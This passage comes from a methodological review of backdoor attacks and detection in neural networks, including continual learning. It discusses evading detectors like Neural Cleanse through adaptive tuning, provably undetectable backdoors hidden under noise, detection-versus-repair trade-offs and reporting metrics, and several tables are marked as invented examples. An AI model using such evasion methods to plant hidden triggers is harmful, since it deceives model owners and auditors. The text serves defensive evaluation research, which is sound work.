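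A defence can also fail against an attack that was not tuned to evade it. Qiu and colleagues distinguish adaptive attacks, whose designers know the defence, from ordinary attacks that pass because the defence works poorly with the given data, network or settings. ABS, which looks for a few neurons that carry the backdoor, missed a simple patch backdoor with a poison rate of 11% and an ASR near 100%. MNTD failed after a slight change to its settings. If an attack tuned against ABS passes, it might therefore have passed without the tuning.

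Testing both versions of the attack against both versions of the detector can settle this. The detection rates below are invented, and all use the same false positive rate:

| Attack | Default detector | Detector revised after the attack became known |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 85% |
| Tuned to the default detector | 15% | 70% |

Tuning the attack lowers detection from 80% to 15%, and revising the detector raises it back to 70%. A paper that reported only the 15% would give the attacker's best case. Readers also couldn't tell whether the tuning had helped, because the default detector might have caught just 15% of the original backdoors too.

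### From default settings to an informed defender

A tester can prepare the defender to different degrees, and each degree supports a different claim when the attack still passes:

| Defender | Preparation | What a missed backdoor supports |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Runs the published code with its published settings | The attack evades the tool as many people would use it |
| Calibrated | Chooses settings and thresholds with clean models and known attacks | The attack evades the method, and a poor threshold is not the reason |
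| Informed | Designs a detector for this family of attacks, without knowing the trigger, target label or random choices | The attack may stay hidden after its method becomes public |

Eggen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, another method that reconstructs triggers, with default settings. They also discuss an informed defender, who knows how strongly the attacker changed the parameters and can estimate the direction of the change. They conjecture that no practical test would help this defender much, but did not build one. Their experiments therefore support only the claim in the first row.

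To calibrate the defences in Lukas and Kerschbaum's tests, the defender planted a BadNets backdoor in a model of their own for each combination of data set, network and amount of trusted data. The defender knew the trigger, so they could measure ASR during each trial repair and choose the settings that gave the lowest ASR while reducing accuracy by at most 2 points. The defender then used these settings against every attack. Because the settings were tuned on BadNets, the results for that attack partly reflect the tuning, and the other five attacks are a fairer test.

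An informed defender can reverse a result. In the final round of the Trojan Detection Challenge, new detectors perfectly recognised an attack that had evaded the established ones. Tests against informed defenders are uncommon, and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* notes that existing attacks have not been systematically evaluated even against the latest published defences.

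The final test of an informed detector needs models that were not used to develop it, with new seeds, triggers and target labels. Otherwise the detector may have learned to recognise only the backdoors used in its development. The attacker could adapt to the new detector, and the defender could adapt again. This exchange could continue indefinitely, so a paper should report who adapted last and how many variants each side tried.

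### Undetectability against robustness

An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive repair may have to make it easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum studied this trade-off in 2023 by varying the number of altered training images. They expected that altering too many images would expose the attack, while altering too few would make the backdoor easy for the owner to remove.

They measured the two properties separately. In the detection test, a coin flip decided whether the defender received a poisoned or a clean model, and the defender had to say which it was. In the repair test, the defender altered a poisoned model using a small set of trusted images. Their repair method moves the model's internal features away from their old positions while keeping the parameters close to their old values. They called a model repaired if its ASR was at most 5% and it had lost no more than 2 points of accuracy.

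With trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, this method reduced the ASR of all six attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 0% and 4%. On ImageNet, the same share left BadNets with an ASR of 20% and two other attacks with 44% and 48%. Raising the share to 2.5% reduced the ASR of every attack to 5% or less. Each figure comes from a single run, but the ImageNet results suggest that robustness depends greatly on how much clean data the defender has.

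Repair did lower accuracy more when there was more poison, by about 1 point for a CIFAR-10 model with 10 altered images in its training data and nearly 2 points for one with 2,000. The evidence that more poison makes detection easier is less complete, because detectability hardly increased once ASR was almost 100%. Beyond that point, an attacker could apparently add poison to make the backdoor more robust with little extra risk from this detector, although a filter on the training data might still find the extra images.

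Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed two attacks with their own defences in mind. One altered only training data and used several triggers. Its ASR stayed at 35% or more after repair, even when the trusted images equalled 5% of the training set, but it was easy to detect. The other required control of the whole training process and was hard to repair or detect, as described earlier. The trade-off held for the attackers who could only poison data, but not for the one who controlled training.

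Model size also affected the results. On CLIP, complete repair sometimes lowered accuracy by up to 8 points, but the detector still reliably identified the backdoored models.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) tests a related trade-off and reports an ASR of 98.5% on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.1%, or 50 images. BadNets needed fewer in the 2023 study, reaching 99% with 20 images. The 2025 attack's advantage is that its poisoned images closely resemble clean ones, according to seven stealth metrics. To escape the trade-off between detection and repair, an attack would also need a low detection rate for the finished model and a high ASR after repair, both at the same poison rate.

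*LADDER* (2024) tested small patches of random noise at different strengths and found a trade-off in trigger design. It measured robustness as the average ASR after the images were preprocessed. A backdoor that survives image compression may still disappear when the owner repairs or updates the model, so calling it "robust" tells readers little unless the paper specifies what it survived.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

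Experiments can test only detectors that exist, but a proof can cover detectors that nobody has built, provided its assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir gave the first such proofs for backdoors in 2022.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) explains that these proofs cover black-box detectors, which can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and white-box detectors, which see every parameter and the training data. The black-box result applies to any type of model. One of the white-box results applies to classifiers that combine fixed random features with a trained linear layer.

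That white-box result assumes that no efficient algorithm solves a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The guarantee covers only detectors that are also efficient.

Under these conditions, the detector's advantage,

$$\text{Adv}=|\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}| ,$$

approaches zero as the problem grows. A detector that flags 5% of clean models would flag only slightly more than 5% of backdoored ones. Neither a better threshold nor full knowledge of the attack's method would change this.

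Collins and colleagues built the backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and their tests detected no difference between backdoored and clean models in parameters or outputs. Most of these tests used an approximation to the distribution in the proof. The work shows that the backdoor can be built in practice, but a finite set of tests cannot confirm that every efficient detector would fail.

Whether a backdoor can be detected is a separate question from whether it is useful to the attacker. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that an outsider without the secret key to their construction can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides. Experiments can address the same concern by testing triggers on clean models to see whether they work without the backdoor.

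Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability for certain deep networks. The backdoored and honest models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power would fail. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is $\varepsilon$, then for every detector

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le\varepsilon .$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 and a false positive rate of 5%, no detector could catch more than 8% of the backdoored models. This limit holds without cryptographic assumptions, but they are still needed to ensure that outsiders cannot efficiently find the inputs that the backdoor gives its owner.

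The result requires a fixed random first layer, limits on how much the later layers stretch or shrink differences, and whole-number inputs. The backdoor also differs in kind, because it lets its owner take any input and find a different input that produces almost the same output. It has no target label, so ASR as defined here does not apply.

### Backdoored models against noise-matched clean ones

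*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to pretrained image classifiers. The attack hides a small structured change under random noise in the final layers. The proof of undetectability assumes that sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem, is computationally hard. The defender runs in polynomial time, sees all the parameters and may know the attack's method, but doesn't know the trigger, target label or random choices.

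A proof also needs a definition of a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues take the original classifier and add the same kind of noise without the backdoor. The resulting model almost always gives the same answers as the original, so they argue that any sound detector must call it clean. An efficient detector that could tell this model from the backdoored one would also solve the sparse PCA problem.

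They tested three detectors on three networks and three data sets, with ten pairs of backdoored and noise-matched models for each of the nine combinations. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Detector | Backdoored models flagged, of 90 | Noise-matched clean models flagged, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 | 31 |
| FeatureRE | 29 | 28 |
| UNICORN | 28 | 15 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were no better than chance. FeatureRE flagged nearly every model of one network type and none of the others. UNICORN flagged 31% of the backdoored models and 17% of the clean ones. If the models were independent, chance would produce a difference this large in only about 2% of tests, so UNICORN probably had some ability to find this backdoor.

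The study's main summary, an average advantage of 0.12, is harder to interpret. Because the advantage is an absolute value, chance differences in either direction raise it. If a detector flagged 30% of models at random, its average advantage over groups of ten backdoored and ten clean models would be about 0.16, not zero. Neural Cleanse averaged 0.14 even though it flagged slightly more clean models than backdoored ones. Reporting the signed difference would avoid this problem.

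A simple accuracy check might have done better than all three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the noise-matched ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy (standard deviation 0.6 points), while the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points). If these accuracies were normally distributed, flagging every model below 85.5% would catch about 95% of the backdoored models and 2% of the clean ones. The theorem describes the limit as the layers become very wide, so this does not refute it, but it suggests that some of the tested models were too small for the guarantee to hold in practice. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, so the same check would work poorly for that model.

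Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce models like the noise-matched ones. This matters because a detector that reads parameters can treat two models differently even when they give the same answers. If a defender could recognise the added noise, the detector would flag backdoored and noise-matched models alike, as the theorem requires. But it might still work well on real downloads if honest providers rarely add such noise.

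Eggen and colleagues avoid this reference model, but they conjecture, without proof, that their own attack is undetectable to an auditor who cannot train clean models. The owner of a continually trained model may be able to train clean models, at least for a short sequence of tasks, in which case the conjecture does not apply.

Undetectability also does not guarantee persistence. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers on clean data for 20 epochs, using about 1% as many images as the original training:

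| Data set and network | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 99.5% | Above 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| House numbers, vision transformer | 95.5% | 63.6% |
| Traffic signs, ConvNet | 75.0% | 4.9% |

The theorem applies to all five rows, but the backdoor almost disappeared in two of them. An owner who updates the model may remove a backdoor that no efficient detector could find, or leave it fully working.

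### Reporting success and detectability together

A plot can show both properties without reducing them to one number. The horizontal axis is ASR, and the vertical axis is the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, such as 5%. A detection rate equal to the false positive rate is no better than chance. Each point represents one attack at one poison rate and checkpoint, averaged over seeds. Attacks that work well and are hard to detect appear at the bottom right. Joining the points for successive checkpoints shows whether a backdoor becomes harder to detect as it fades.

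Testers should also compare attacks at similar ASRs, since an ASR floor only removes the weakest attacks. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and Kerschbaum found that BadNets with 5 altered images had an ASR of 69% and a detection AUC of 0.56. A clean-label version needed 750 images to reach an ASR of 60%, and its AUC was 0.81. The clean-label attack was easier to detect in the finished model at a similar ASR, even though its labels were correct. When two attacks have different ASRs, a tester can vary the poison rate of each and compare their curves of detection AUC against ASR.

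A single combined measure is undetected success, which is the average ASR over all backdoored models when each model that the detector flags counts as zero. If $s_i$ is the ASR of model $i$, and $D_i$ is 1 when the detector flags it and 0 otherwise, then

$$U=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(1-D_i)=\bar s\,(1-\bar D)-\operatorname{Cov}(s,D) .$$

Here $\bar s$ is the average ASR and $\bar D$ is the detection rate. If ASR and detection are independent across models, the covariance is zero and undetected success is simply ASR multiplied by the share of models that the detector misses. Two invented attacks show how this can change a ranking:

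| Attack | ASR | Detection rate | Undetected success if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 90% | 9.9% | 9% to 10% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 48% | 40% to 60% |

Attack A works more often, but B's undetected success rate is almost five times as high. The last column shows the possible rates if success and detection are not independent. Suppose B works perfectly in 60 of 100 models and fails completely in the rest. Undetected success is 40% if the 20 flagged models are all among the working ones, and 60% if they are all among the failures.

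Attack success and detection are often not independent, because a stronger backdoor can be easier to detect. Neural Cleanse, for example, has more trouble finding a backdoor with a low ASR, so it tends to catch the models in which the attack works best. Multiplying the average ASR by the average miss rate then overstates undetected success. Input screening has a similar problem if the triggers that most reliably change the model's answer are also the easiest to recognise. In both cases, testers should count undetected successes directly.

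Papers should report the ASR and detection rate alongside undetected success, because different attacks can produce the same combined figure. An undetected success of 48% could come from an attack with an ASR of 96% and a detection rate of 50%, or from one with an ASR of 48% that the detector never finds. A better detector might stop much of the first attack without affecting the second. Papers should also report the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every model reduces undetected success to zero but is useless.

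Continual learning can make the two numbers move in opposite directions. The next table takes the ASRs from the invented cat-and-dog example and adds invented detection rates at a 5% false positive rate. It assumes independence and treats each checkpoint as a separate inspection:

| After training on | ASR, poisoned / clean model | Detection rate | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 99% / 2% | 90% | 10% |
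| Task 2 | 80% / 4% | 60% | 32% |
| Task 3 | 45% / 6% | 20% | 36% |

The backdoor loses more than half of its strength, but undetected success more than triples because detection falls faster than strength does. An owner who withdraws a model at the first alarm would have stopped using many of these models by the third task, and so would need the number of successful attacks before detection instead.

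### What a continual-learning study should report

Tajalli and colleagues recommend supporting claims of stealth with measurements of images, features and parameters, not with one metric or one defence. In continual learning, readers also need enough detail to separate the attack's effects from those of later training:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Attack | The tasks poisoned, the number and share of altered examples, the attacker's control over training, and any tuning to a defence |
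| Learning method | The penalty or replay settings, the contents of the replay buffer, the learning-rate schedule, and whether the model knows the task during testing |
| Clean baselines | Accuracy, response to the same trigger and detector score, for clean models trained on the same task sequence |
| Seeds | The number of independently trained pairs of poisoned and clean models, and the spread of their differences |
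| Task order | Every order tested and the position of the poisoned task in each |
| Each checkpoint | Accuracy on every task so far, ASR on the poisoned task, true and false positive rates, and undetected success |
| Defender access | Which data, labels, parameters, outputs and earlier checkpoints the defender has, and when |
| Calibration | The models used to choose settings and thresholds, kept separate from the test models, and the false positive rate per check and per sequence |
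| Adaptation | What each side knew about the other, which side adapted last, and the results before and after |
| Repair | The accuracy limit, accuracy by class, and ASR both straight after repair and after the next update |
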